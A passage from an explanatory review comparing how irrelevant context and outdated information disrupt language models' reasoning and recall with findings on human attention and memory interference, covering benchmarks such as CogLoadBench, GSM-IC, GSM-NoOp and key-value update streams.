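| Adding a second task: multiply two numbers | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Shuffling the lines within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Mixing the lines of different problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Leaving part of the target to inference | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

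The largest drops in scores on word problems and chains came from changes that added no distracting material. Mixing the lines of different problems lowered scores by 34 points on word problems, and replacing the name of a substance with "the latter" lowered them by 37 points on chains. A model that fails on a messy prompt may therefore be having trouble piecing the problem together, and removing the distractors might not be enough to fix the failure.

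### Similarity to the target

Irrelevant speech disrupts people's memory more when it is related in meaning to what they have to recall. Gupta and colleagues cite Marsh, Hughes and Jones (2009), who found this in a task where people recalled items by category. The size of the effect depended on the kind of processing the recall task required.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of distractor similarity in word problems. The researchers took 100 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. They varied the sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its number to produce a set of 58,052 problems called GSM-IC.

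The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which shows the model a solution written out in steps, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample with distractors. The topic of the added sentence made the largest difference:

| Property of the added sentence | Accuracy when similar | Accuracy when different |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
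| People named | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Size of the number | 70.2% | 74.6% |

An off-topic sentence about someone's shoe size thus did much less harm than one about the subject of the problem. Both scores are well below 95%, but part of that gap may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so some of the original successes may have been lucky, and any change to the wording could have undone them.

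Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved every version of only 6 of the 100 original problems. This measure is strict because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Some of the errors were intrusions from the distractor. One problem says that a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, and asks what she will spend on soap in a year, which is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Under one prompt, the model wrote that Maria buys a new bar every 10 months and arrived at $960. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, without accounting for a bar lasting two months. A distractor can therefore disrupt a calculation even when the model doesn't use a number from it.

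The same study introduced an instruction that many later researchers have tried: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." It raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% and the number of problems solved in every version from 6 to 15. Merely telling the model to solve grade-school maths problems made no significant difference. On Teker and colleagues' Stroop images, however, a model did worse when told to ignore the written word, perhaps because that instruction, unlike "Feel free to ignore", named the distractor.

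In CogLoadBench, similar distractors lowered accuracy by 8 points on word problems and 31 on analogies, but raised it by 4 on chain problems. Gupta and colleagues argue that a similar word problem suggests a competing operation and a similar analogy suggests a competing rule, while the question in a chain problem names a substance that identifies the right chain. Marsh and colleagues also found that the harm from related material depends on the task.

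The word problems are the best evidence for this explanation, because the question always makes clear which object to count. Even there, the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.5 points and Qwen3-14B lost 1.5, which is within the margin of error.

The drop on analogies is harder to interpret. When all the examples show the same relation, such as states and their cities, but some use a different rule, the new pair may fit several rules equally well. Only the request for "the same pattern" in the published prompt ties the new pair to its own examples. Choosing at random among the three possible rules would give 33%, and the models scored 21%, so they often seem to have followed the more numerous competing examples, which may be a sensible response to an ambiguous question.

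### Plausibility as part of the problem

Shi and colleagues cite three studies, from 1979, 1999 and 2002, showing that irrelevant information in word problems also lowers the accuracy of some children and even adults. A solver has to decide whether a number matters, and its inclusion in the problem is a reason to think it does.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of problems called GSM-NoOp, each with a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In an example reprinted in The Standard's *Simple maths that stump AI*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them are a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, and wrongly subtracting them gives 185.

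Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing the models several solved examples of the same question, or examples with similar irrelevant clauses, did not solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may instead have assumed that the clause was there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its original GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem in which a reasonable solver might use the added clause. On the remaining 117, accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower with distractors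 than without them, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This suggests that these models probably don't have a general inability to ignore irrelevant clauses. But with only 117 problems and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the result rules out a 30-point drop but not a drop of 3 or 4 points.

The filtering may also have removed the most effective distractors. One rejected clause gave the same bags' weight last season, which a careful reader would probably ignore. If language models misjudge the same clauses when they audit a problem as when they solve it, an audit by a model will discard the problems that models get wrong. A second model kept 36% of the problems, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only weakly on which to keep. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero on the second model's selection.

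Giving the rejected problems to people would help decide between the explanations. If most people also subtracted the small kiwis, the errors would reflect how readers normally interpret such clauses. If people ignored the clauses, that would strengthen the original conclusion that models are unusually distractible.

### The amount of distracting material

According to Gupta and colleagues, Harp and Mayer (1998) found that adding interesting but irrelevant details to a lesson made people worse at recalling its main ideas and at applying what they had read to new problems. Gupta and colleagues expect the harm in people to grow with the number of distractors, but they leave this hypothesis for a future experiment.

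In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of distractors directly. They generated word problems from networks of quantities, which let them add quantities that do not affect the answer. Each problem in their benchmark, GSM-DC, has 1 to 15 of these distractors and takes two to five steps to solve.

All six models got worse as distractors were added. On five-step problems, the share of solutions in which every step was correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final answers remained correct more often than full solutions, so a user who wants only the answer would notice less harm.

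Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more steeply on problems with more steps. They describe the error rate E with m distractors as roughly

E ∝ m^δ,

where the exponent δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. Going from one distractor to fifteen would then multiply errors by about 1.3 in two-step problems and 3.8 in five-step problems. The second figure cannot apply to the step scores above. Grok's error rate was already 57% with one distractor, and it rose to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The exponents are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, even if deeper problems do suffer more.

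The models in CogLoadBench lost little accuracy with moderate numbers of distractors when the target was easy to identify. Accuracy on word problems fell by 2.5 points with 19 other problems in the prompt, and by 14 points with 49. On analogies, four distractors lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 51.4%. Each added analogy shows another possible rule, so it increases competition between rules as well as the length of the prompt.

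Irrelevant text has little effect on average accuracy when it contains no plausible alternative to the answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know" at a rate of one for every ten words. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.0% with the fillers and 84.5% without. Swapping two adjacent letters in one word in ten lowered its score to 56.9%. However, the fillers added only about four tokens to a 59-token problem in the length comparison, so this result is weak evidence about long prompts. In tests that provide better evidence, 10,000 tokens of meaningless text usually changed average accuracy by a few points at most.

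Real documents produced much larger losses. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Increasing the number of passages from 1 to 50 lowered the score on contracts from 74.4 to 47.5. Increasing the number of scientific papers from one to seven lowered it from 45.7 to 23.7. They chose the extra material at random, but contracts often contain similar clauses, so even a random passage may contain a competing answer.

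### The position of the distractor

These studies do not show whether a distractor does more harm at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt. Shi and colleagues always put the distractor just before the question, Yang and colleagues scattered distractors among the relevant sentences, and Gupta and colleagues kept the target's relative position the same across the conditions they compared. Comparing results between the studies would not isolate the effect of position, because the models and distractors differ too.

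In CogLoadBench, distractors did more harm when they interrupted the target. Shuffling the lines within each word problem lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Mixing the lines of different problems, with the same text and number of distractors, lowered it to 55.1%. Interrupting the target therefore lowered accuracy by about 21 points beyond the effect of disorder within the problems. The corresponding drops were 12 points for chains and 10.5 for analogies.

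The closest human result that Gupta and colleagues cite is from Chandler and Sweller (1991), who found that people can learn more when related information appears in one place than when they have to combine it from separate sources. The effect in models is in the same direction, but Chandler and Sweller separated pieces of useful information without necessarily placing distractors between them.

### Stable averages that hide changed answers

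A distractor can change many answers without changing average accuracy if it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested for this by placing 10,000 tokens of random-letter pseudo-words before exam and factual questions. They ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different sets of pseudo-words.

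For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. The usual measure is the average of Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also computed

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|,

which ignores the sign of each change. Suppose one question goes from 90% correct to 40% and another from 40% to 90%. The average change is zero, while the instability is 50 points.

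Random variation between repeated attempts would produce some instability even if the added text had no effect, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this variation by resampling the attempts without added text, and subtracted it. After this correction, GPT-5.4 had an instability of 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. Its average change was −2.1 points, but its accuracy fell by 26 points on the tenth of the questions where it lost the most. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an average change of +0.3 points and a loss of 10 points on its worst tenth. Across all models and question sets, the largest loss on the worst tenth was 53 points, for Mistral Large 3 on graduate-level science questions.

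The affected questions differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes on the same MMLU-Pro questions averaged 0.00, and whether a question was ambiguous did not predict how it would change. The best predictor was a model's uncertainty, meaning how inconsistently it answered a question without added text. Questions with higher uncertainty tended to change more, but uncertainty did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse, and its correlation with the amount of change was only 0.21 once Zhang and colleagues measured the two on separate attempts.

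Instability was higher when the added text was more natural, a conversation in which the model answered other questions from the same set, than when it was pseudo-words, perhaps because the format resembled the task. Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words had some effect. For GPT-5.4, the changes from 10 tokens correlated at only 0.08 with those from 10,000, so a long distractor may affect a question that a short one did not.

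Pseudo-words share almost nothing with the question or the answer, so competition probably does not explain these changes. Models apparently have at least two weaknesses. Similar or plausible material makes particular wrong answers more likely, and almost any added text can change an uncertain answer, for better or worse. Average accuracy reveals the first weakness much better than the second. Similarly, a reliable average Stroop effect in people does not show that the word impairs performance on every trial.

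### Load theory's two predictions

How much a distractor harms a person's performance depends partly on how demanding the task is. Nilli Lavie's load theory distinguishes two kinds of demand that have opposite effects on distraction. Perceptual load is how much the task requires a person to perceive, and it is high when, for example, they have to find a letter among many similar ones. Memory load is how much they have to keep in mind while doing the task.

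As *What's on your mind?* (2022) explains the theory, people cannot help using all of their perceptual capacity. If the task needs only some of it, the rest spills over to distractors. If the task needs all of it, distractors go unprocessed. High perceptual load should therefore reduce distraction. *From Flow to Fuse* (2021) gives the other half: keeping distractors out of mind takes the same limited resources as complex thinking, so a high memory load should increase distraction. (Cognitive load theory, on which Gupta and colleagues based CogLoadBench, is a separate theory about learning and problem solving. It distinguishes the difficulty of a task from the burden that its presentation adds.)

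*Look at That Distractor* (2025) reports a small test of the perceptual prediction in virtual reality. Four of the 14 people doing a demanding visual task noticed the distractors, compared with 10 of the 14 doing an easy one. The difference is statistically significant, but people can notice a distractor without performing worse because of it.

To test either prediction, researchers have to vary load and distraction together. They would measure the loss of accuracy from a distractor under low load and again under high load, and then compute

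change in interference = loss under high load − loss under low load.

Load theory predicts that distractors interfere less when perceptual load is high and more when memory load is high. No one appears to have published a test of both predictions on language models.

CogLoadBench comes close to testing whether memory load makes distractors more harmful. In one of its secondary tasks, the model must remember the words "TIGER, RED, JULY" and report them with its answer. Adding this task lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on analogies and 1.3 on chains, and had practically no effect on word problems. But the prompts contained distractors both with and without the memory task, so the losses could come from doing two tasks at once, even if the distractors interfered no more than before. The memory task is also easier for a model than for a person, because the three words stay in the prompt and the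 model can copy them.

GSM-DC varies both the amount of distraction and the number of reasoning steps. Distraction lowers performance more on problems with more steps, which fits the memory prediction if longer solutions require keeping track of more intermediate results. But these problems also contain more relevant text, which might count as perceptual load, and the models write down their intermediate results, which may reduce the memory load. Because the experiment changes both kinds of load at once, it cannot separate their effects.

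Perceptual load has no obvious equivalent in a transformer, which doesn't have a capacity that an easy task leaves unused. Adding relevant material could still reduce distraction, as load theory predicts for people, but the reason would be that attention weights have a fixed total. In the earlier softmax example, one useful token among 100 irrelevant ones received 35% of a head's weight. Five useful tokens with the same score would together receive 73%. An experiment could test this by adding relevant text while keeping the number of reasoning steps the same.

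None of these studies gave people and models the same distracting problems. Gupta and colleagues leave a matched human study to future work, but they predict how people would perform on each part of CogLoadBench. They expect mixing lines from different problems to disrupt people more than shuffling lines within a problem, as was true for the models. They also expect distractors from the target's subject area to cause more errors than distractors from other areas. On chain problems, however, the models scored 4 points higher with distractors from the same subject area, so these problems would be a good place to look for a difference between people and models.

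## Outdated information that blocks newer information

An outdated fact can be an especially confusing distractor, because it used to be the right answer and has the same form as the fact that replaced it. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The current reading is 125, and the two earlier ones are distractors.

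Psychologists study this problem with the AB-AC design, in which people learn to pair a cue (A) with one response (B) and then with a new response (C). According to *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), answering B when asked for the new response indicates proactive interference, in which older information impairs recall of newer information. Answering C when asked for the old response indicates retroactive interference, the reverse effect.

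| Question about the patient | Correct answer | Answers that reveal an intrusion | Kind of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the blood pressure now? | 125 | 120 or 128 | Proactive |
| What was it at first? | 120 | 128 or 125 | Retroactive |

### Interference and forgetting in people

Proactive interference builds up quickly in people. In the Brown–Peterson task, people study a short list, do a demanding task and then recall the list. According to *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, interference grows over about four or five trials with similar material, and most of it comes from the last three or four trials. Changing the material, for instance from digits to consonants, reduces interference substantially. Mercer, in *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory*, traces this "release" from interference to Wickens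 and colleagues (1963). The release suggests that people use the type of material as a cue to exclude earlier lists of a different type.

Interference also depends on how much people have to remember. *When Load is Low, Working Memory is Shielded From Long-Term Memory's Influence* cites experiments in which earlier trials impaired recall only when the current items exceeded the capacity of working memory, the small store that people use for the task at hand. But in other experiments, people found it harder to reject an item from a recent trial than a completely new one, which contradicts this finding.

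Wang and Sun say that people differ from their models because human recall stops getting much worse after a certain number of old items. They cite Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), *Updating of working memory*, for this plateau, and explain it by saying that people actively unbind old items before storing new ones. But those experiments used at most 20 updates per trial, while the model tests go up to 400. One of the experiments' main results also suggests that unbinding is incomplete. People remembered letters or patterns in several positions and repeatedly replaced them with new ones. They were quicker when an old item came back in its former position than in a different one, so the discarded pairing had left a trace. Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues (2011), in *Control of interference during working memory updating*, found that continuous updating makes people more susceptible to proactive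 interference, because it prevents them from binding items strongly to their contexts.

People can also forget on purpose, which psychologists call directed forgetting. Wang and Sun cite Festini and Reuter-Lorenz (2014), who found that it reduces proactive interference in working memory. But some interference can remain. *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction* describes a task in which people see two blocks of words and must remember only the second. When the first block contains a word from the same category as the target, people recall the target less often and sometimes answer with the word they were supposed to forget.

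### Up to 400 values for each key

Wang and Sun adapted the design for language models. Their prompts contain a stream of key-value pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: moraine". Each of the 46 keys receives between 3 and 400 values, in shuffled order, and the model has to report the last value of every key. The prompt names the keys to track both before and after the stream.

Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly in all the models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. If n is the number of updates per key, this means

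accuracy ≈ a − b log n.

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 100 to 200 updates lowered it about as much as going from 5 to 10. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of a random order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came just before the correct one. As updates increased, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, although many wrong answers still came from the first few updates.

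Adding updates also makes the prompt longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream at a fixed length and varied how many of its 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% correct with two keys and less than 5% correct with 46. Neither prompt length nor the number of old values per key can explain this drop, because both stayed the same. The experiment shows that accuracy falls when the model has to track many things at once, much as interference appears in people when they have to remember larger sets.

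Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of old values more directly in *When Context Changes*. They repeatedly reassigned one variable and used unrelated lines to keep the prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed, and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models, including GPT-4o, made no mistakes on 320-line prompts without updates, but made some with 64 old values.

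Some small models can handle a moderate number of updates to a single key. In *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored above 95% through 32 updates and 81% at 64, while Mistral-7B scored only 44% at 16. Storing the models' parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, lowered Qwen's score at 64 updates to 68% and Mistral's at 16 to 37%. This extra loss occurred with words, such as moods and occupations, but not with numbers.

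Newer models do much better on the simple version of the task. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of Guo and colleagues' 36 prompts, even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still had trouble with simulated warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations. Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Opus in 18, though nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state. However, each operation in these logs depends on earlier ones, so some errors may be mistakes in a long calculation rather than interference from old values.

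### Recalling the first value and the latest value

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both kinds of interference with the same streams. Each of 46 categories receives N values, with N ranging from 3 to 300, and the model has to report either the first value or the latest one. To summarise a model's accuracy A(N), in percent, they compute an endurance score:

score = ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300.

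This is the area under the accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in interference. A perfect model would score 100 × log₁₀(301/4), or about 188.

All 39 models with complete data scored higher on first values than on latest values, by 69.5 points on average. The error figures in the table come from 54 models, some with incomplete data.

| Result | First value (retroactive) | Latest value (proactive) |
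|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at N = 3 | 94% | 94% |
| Average accuracy at N = 300 | 25% | 3% |
| Errors that gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Errors that gave another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Errors that gave a value absent from the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Variation in endurance scores explained by model size | 49% | 6% |

The gap between first-value and latest-value scores varied widely across models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. OpenAI's o4-mini also scored exactly 22.0 for latest values. A model would get this score if it answered perfectly at N = 3 and got nothing right from N = 10 onwards, assuming straight lines between the measured points. It would be strange for o1 to recall the first of 300 values perfectly but never the latest of 10, so these scores may partly reflect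 a failure to give usable answers.

The two questions may also differ in how hard their answers are to find. If the 46 initial pairs come before all the updates, as the task description suggests, every first value is in the opening 46 lines. The updates are in random order, so the latest values are more scattered. With many updates, a reader would have to go back about 200 lines from the end, on average, to find them all. Some of the gap could therefore come from searching a larger area rather than from proactive interference.

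### Where the findings disagree

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better. Among 30 open models, size and context length together explained 26% of the variation in endurance scores, and only size was a significant predictor. Chattaraj and Raj found that larger models were not significantly better at recalling the latest values. Their sample included six reasoning models, most of which scored poorly on this measure, while Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their analysis. Chattaraj and Raj also had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and assigned GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

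Even among models whose sizes are public, larger ones are not always more resistant to outdated information. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, the score for latest values was 57.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 87.1 for the 70-billion version and 57.2 for the 405-billion version. Size probably still helps, since Guo and colleagues found that larger models could handle more updates before failing.

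The studies also differ on how often models invent values. Wang and Sun saw invented values become common at high loads, while Chattaraj and Raj found them in only 0.2% of errors on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj pooled errors from all loads, which may have made invented values look rarer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Guo and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 333 errors was an invented value, so models don't seem to normally invent values when the prompt contains only a few outdated ones.

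Chattaraj and Raj attribute proactive interference to a bias towards early information, because with N = 3 the intruding values came mostly from near the start. At high N, however, their average position was close to the middle, as it would be if the models chose randomly among the old values. Guo and colleagues found a bias towards recent information instead. With 64 old values, the most recent one accounted for 43% to 64% of the old-value errors in three large models, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. None of these errors was the first value, but there were only 34 errors in total. This pattern is closer to the human one, since *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?* reports that people's intrusions also come mainly from recent trials. The two studies may disagree because Guo and colleagues asked about one variable and Chattaraj and Raj asked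 about 46.

### Whether people show the opposite pattern

Chattaraj and Raj describe their result as the reverse of the typical human pattern, in which new information disrupts old information more than old disrupts new. But they acknowledge that which kind of interference is stronger in people depends on the experiment. Retroactive interference tends to be stronger in immediate tests of paired items, while longer practice with the first pairing or a change of category can make proactive interference stronger. Neither Chattaraj and Raj nor Wang and Sun tested people on their streams. At N = 300, a stream contains 13,800 pairs, and people working from memory would probably do badly on both questions.

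People in AB-AC experiments sometimes make the same kind of error as the models. In *Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating by enhancing and differentiating medial prefrontal cortex*, people who knew the old pairs well had to learn new ones. During learning, intrusions, in which people gave the old partner instead of the new one, were only slightly more common than unrelated errors (rates of about 0.23 and 0.21). On the final test, intrusions were much more common than other errors. The researchers note that people knew the pairs had changed, which may have limited intrusions during learning.

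Chattaraj and Raj suggest that retroactive interference occurs because new values partly overwrite the model's record of the first value, and that proactive interference occurs because old values compete with the latest one at retrieval. But later text cannot overwrite the vectors of earlier tokens in these models, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Retroactive interference must therefore arise when the model looks up the first value and uses it. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* reports that researchers have attributed both kinds of interference in people to retrieval failures, and that poorer encoding of new material may also contribute to proactive interference.

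Retrieval also seems to be the problem when models give outdated values. Guo and colleagues could usually read the current value from a model's internal state even when the model answered with an old one. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) found a similar problem in the n-back task. Models that missed a match had usually attended to the right letter.

### Telling a model to forget

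Wang and Sun tested whether models can do something like directed forgetting. Late in the stream, after most of the old values had appeared, they told the model to forget all previous updates to one key. At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, except in GPT-4.1 mini, where accuracy fell. Telling models to focus on the coming updates, or announcing a new session, did little better. Models could correctly say the answer was near the end of the stream and still fail to give it. Models that reason before answering did no better in most comparisons.

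The instruction to forget also changed which wrong answers the models gave. In streams with 20 updates per key, errors clustered on values just before the instruction, but only for the keys it named. The instruction may have drawn attention to that part of the stream, much as telling a vision model to ignore the written word made it worse at naming ink colours.

Even a clear statement that a value is out of date can lead a model to give that value. In some dialogues, Guo and colleagues repeated an old preference and noted that it was no longer current. Moving this reminder closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case, so better models may not have this problem.

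*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) reports that fine-tuning taught a model to forget on request, while prompts alone did not. Internally, the model still produced the answer and switched to a "forgot" response only in its final layer. The researchers call this pretending to forget. It may be enough if the aim is to keep information out of the answer, but it does not remove the information from the model.

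### Whether the successful reset is gating

One of Wang and Sun's prompt changes helped considerably. They inserted into the stream a mock exchange in which a user asks for the current values, an assistant gives made-up answers, and the user introduces a new batch of updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. Accuracy still declined as the number of updates grew.

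The mock exchange came 120 updates before the final question. With 46 keys, that leaves only two or three updates per key, so a complete reset should have brought accuracy close to its level for very short streams. It would also have caused new errors, because with random ordering about 7% of the keys would have received their last update before the exchange, and the model could no longer have used those updates to answer. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for tasks that need selective access to earlier information.

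They interpret its success as evidence that gating, a process that automatically suppresses or discards outdated information as new items arrive, can reduce interference in models. *Removal of Information from Working Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2013) treats the removal of irrelevant items as a distinct part of updating and introduces a method to measure it separately from general memory functions. Showing this kind of gating in a model would require evidence that the model selectively removes or suppresses an old value when a new one replaces it.

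The mock exchange does not provide that evidence. The experimenters decided when the reset would happen, and it affected all the keys at once. The reset also depended on the prompt's format, since announcing a new session in ordinary words had little effect. Chat models learn from conversations in which a new user message often brings a new task, so the exchange may have led the model to treat the last batch as a separate task.

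The closest human parallel may be release from proactive interference, in which a change of material gives people a cue for excluding earlier lists. Researchers could test this by asking the model for values from before the exchange. If it could still report them, the exchange would be acting as a retrieval cue rather than removing old information. An exchange about an unrelated subject would show whether the new turn is enough by itself. An exchange that closed the earlier batch for only half the keys would be a better test of gating.

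### Sleep-inspired forgetting and external memory

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes SleepGate, which adds a forgetting mechanism to the model itself. The inspiration is the theory that sleep strengthens some memories and weakens others. SleepGate marks a stored entry as outdated when a later one appears to concern the same subject. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model adds

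b = β log r

to the entry's attention score. With β = 5 and r = 0.01, b is about −23, which divides the entry's weight by roughly ten billion before the softmax rescales the weights.

Xie tested this on a transformer with only 793,000 parameters. Accuracy was 99.5% with 5 values for a key and 97.0% with 10, but it fell to 30.5% with 20 and 16.5% with 30. At 30 values, 62% of the answers were outdated values. The 29 outdated entries would have almost no combined weight if each had a bias of −23, so the network had probably stopped classifying many of them as outdated.

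The five comparison methods never scored above 18%, which is weak evidence for SleepGate because these models apparently had not learned the basic task. They did just as badly with a single value, when there was nothing outdated to suppress, and an ordinary transformer scored only 8%. The tested version of SleepGate also skipped the consolidation step, which merges related entries into a summary, so the results do not show whether consolidation helps.

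AI agents often keep notes outside the prompt, and consolidating these notes can do harm. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared notes that an agent wrote for one task at a time with notes that it kept merging over 15 tasks. The merged notes accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast, because repeated summarising removed the conditions under which each lesson applied.

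If an agent keeps every note, outdated notes can displace current ones in search results. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026), a word-matching search always ranked the current note in its top three results when the other notes were neutral, but only 34% of the time when they gave conflicting values for the same item. The agent always used the current note when the search found it, so the failure came from the search rather than the agent's decision.

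Deleting outdated notes would avoid this competition, but current systems rarely do it well. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six memory systems 135 requests to forget information from earlier conversations, including single facts, whole categories and facts that needed updating. They checked whether each system had stored the information, removed it when asked, kept unrelated memories and could still learn similar facts. No system handled more than 1.5% of the requests correctly from start to finish. The systems either left the information recoverable through simple tricks such as role-play or indirect questions, or deleted far more than the user had requested.

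## How irrelevant words change the answer inside the model

When a colour word is printed in ink of a different colour, people can name the ink correctly by suppressing the word or by strengthening their processing of the colour. Psychologists have studied which of these people rely on, and researchers can study the same question in language models. They can measure a model's support for the right answer and for the distractor separately, then change the internal values behind each. The result matters for choosing a remedy, because blocking the distractor won't help much if support for the right answer has also fallen.

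### How the 1990 network strengthens the weaker pathway

In the two-pathway network described earlier, task units strengthen the pathway that the instruction calls for. Its creators, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, explain how. Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and converts the sum, its net input, into an activation between 0 and 1:

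activation = 1/(1 + e^(−net input)).

This curve is steepest where the net input is 0 and almost flat where it is strongly negative. The middle units of both pathways start with a net input of about −4, so they barely respond to a stimulus. The instruction to name colours turns on a task unit that adds about 4 to the net input of every middle unit in the colour pathway. This moves those units to the steep part of the curve, where they respond strongly, even though the added input carries no information about which colour is present.

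If red ink adds 2 to the net input of one middle unit and subtracts 2 from another, as in the network before training, their activations with the task signal are 0.88 and 0.12, a difference of 0.76. Without it, they are 0.12 and 0.002, a difference of 0.12. The word's signal is the same in both cases. If the last connections have the weights given earlier, 1.8 for colours and 3.3 for words, the colour's signal is about three and a half times as strong as the word's with the task signal, but only a little over half as strong without it.

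Control in this network therefore works only by amplifying the relevant pathway, which is a simplification. Cohen and colleagues suspected that attention both excites the relevant pathway and inhibits the other one, but they did not know whether it does both or only one.

The network also predicts that interference depends on the relative strength of the two pathways. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar (1988), who taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. At first, the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not interfere with naming the ink colour. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed.

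*Cognitive control mechanisms resolve conflict through cortical amplification of task-relevant information* (Egner and Hirsch, 2005) tested for both amplification and suppression in the brain. People did a Stroop-like task with faces and written names while a scanner recorded activity in a part of the visual cortex that specialises in faces. After a high-conflict trial, this area responded more strongly to faces when they were the target, but it did not respond less when they were the distractor. The result favours amplification, at least for this task and brain area. Other imaging evidence suggests that the brain inhibits its response to emotional distractors, so they may be an exception.

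### Copying words from the prompt

In a language model, the equivalent measure is the margin between the scores of two possible answers:

margin = logit of the target − logit of the distractor.

A distractor can shrink the margin by raising its own logit or lowering the target's. Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a fall in the target's logit matters only if its competitors' logits fall by less.

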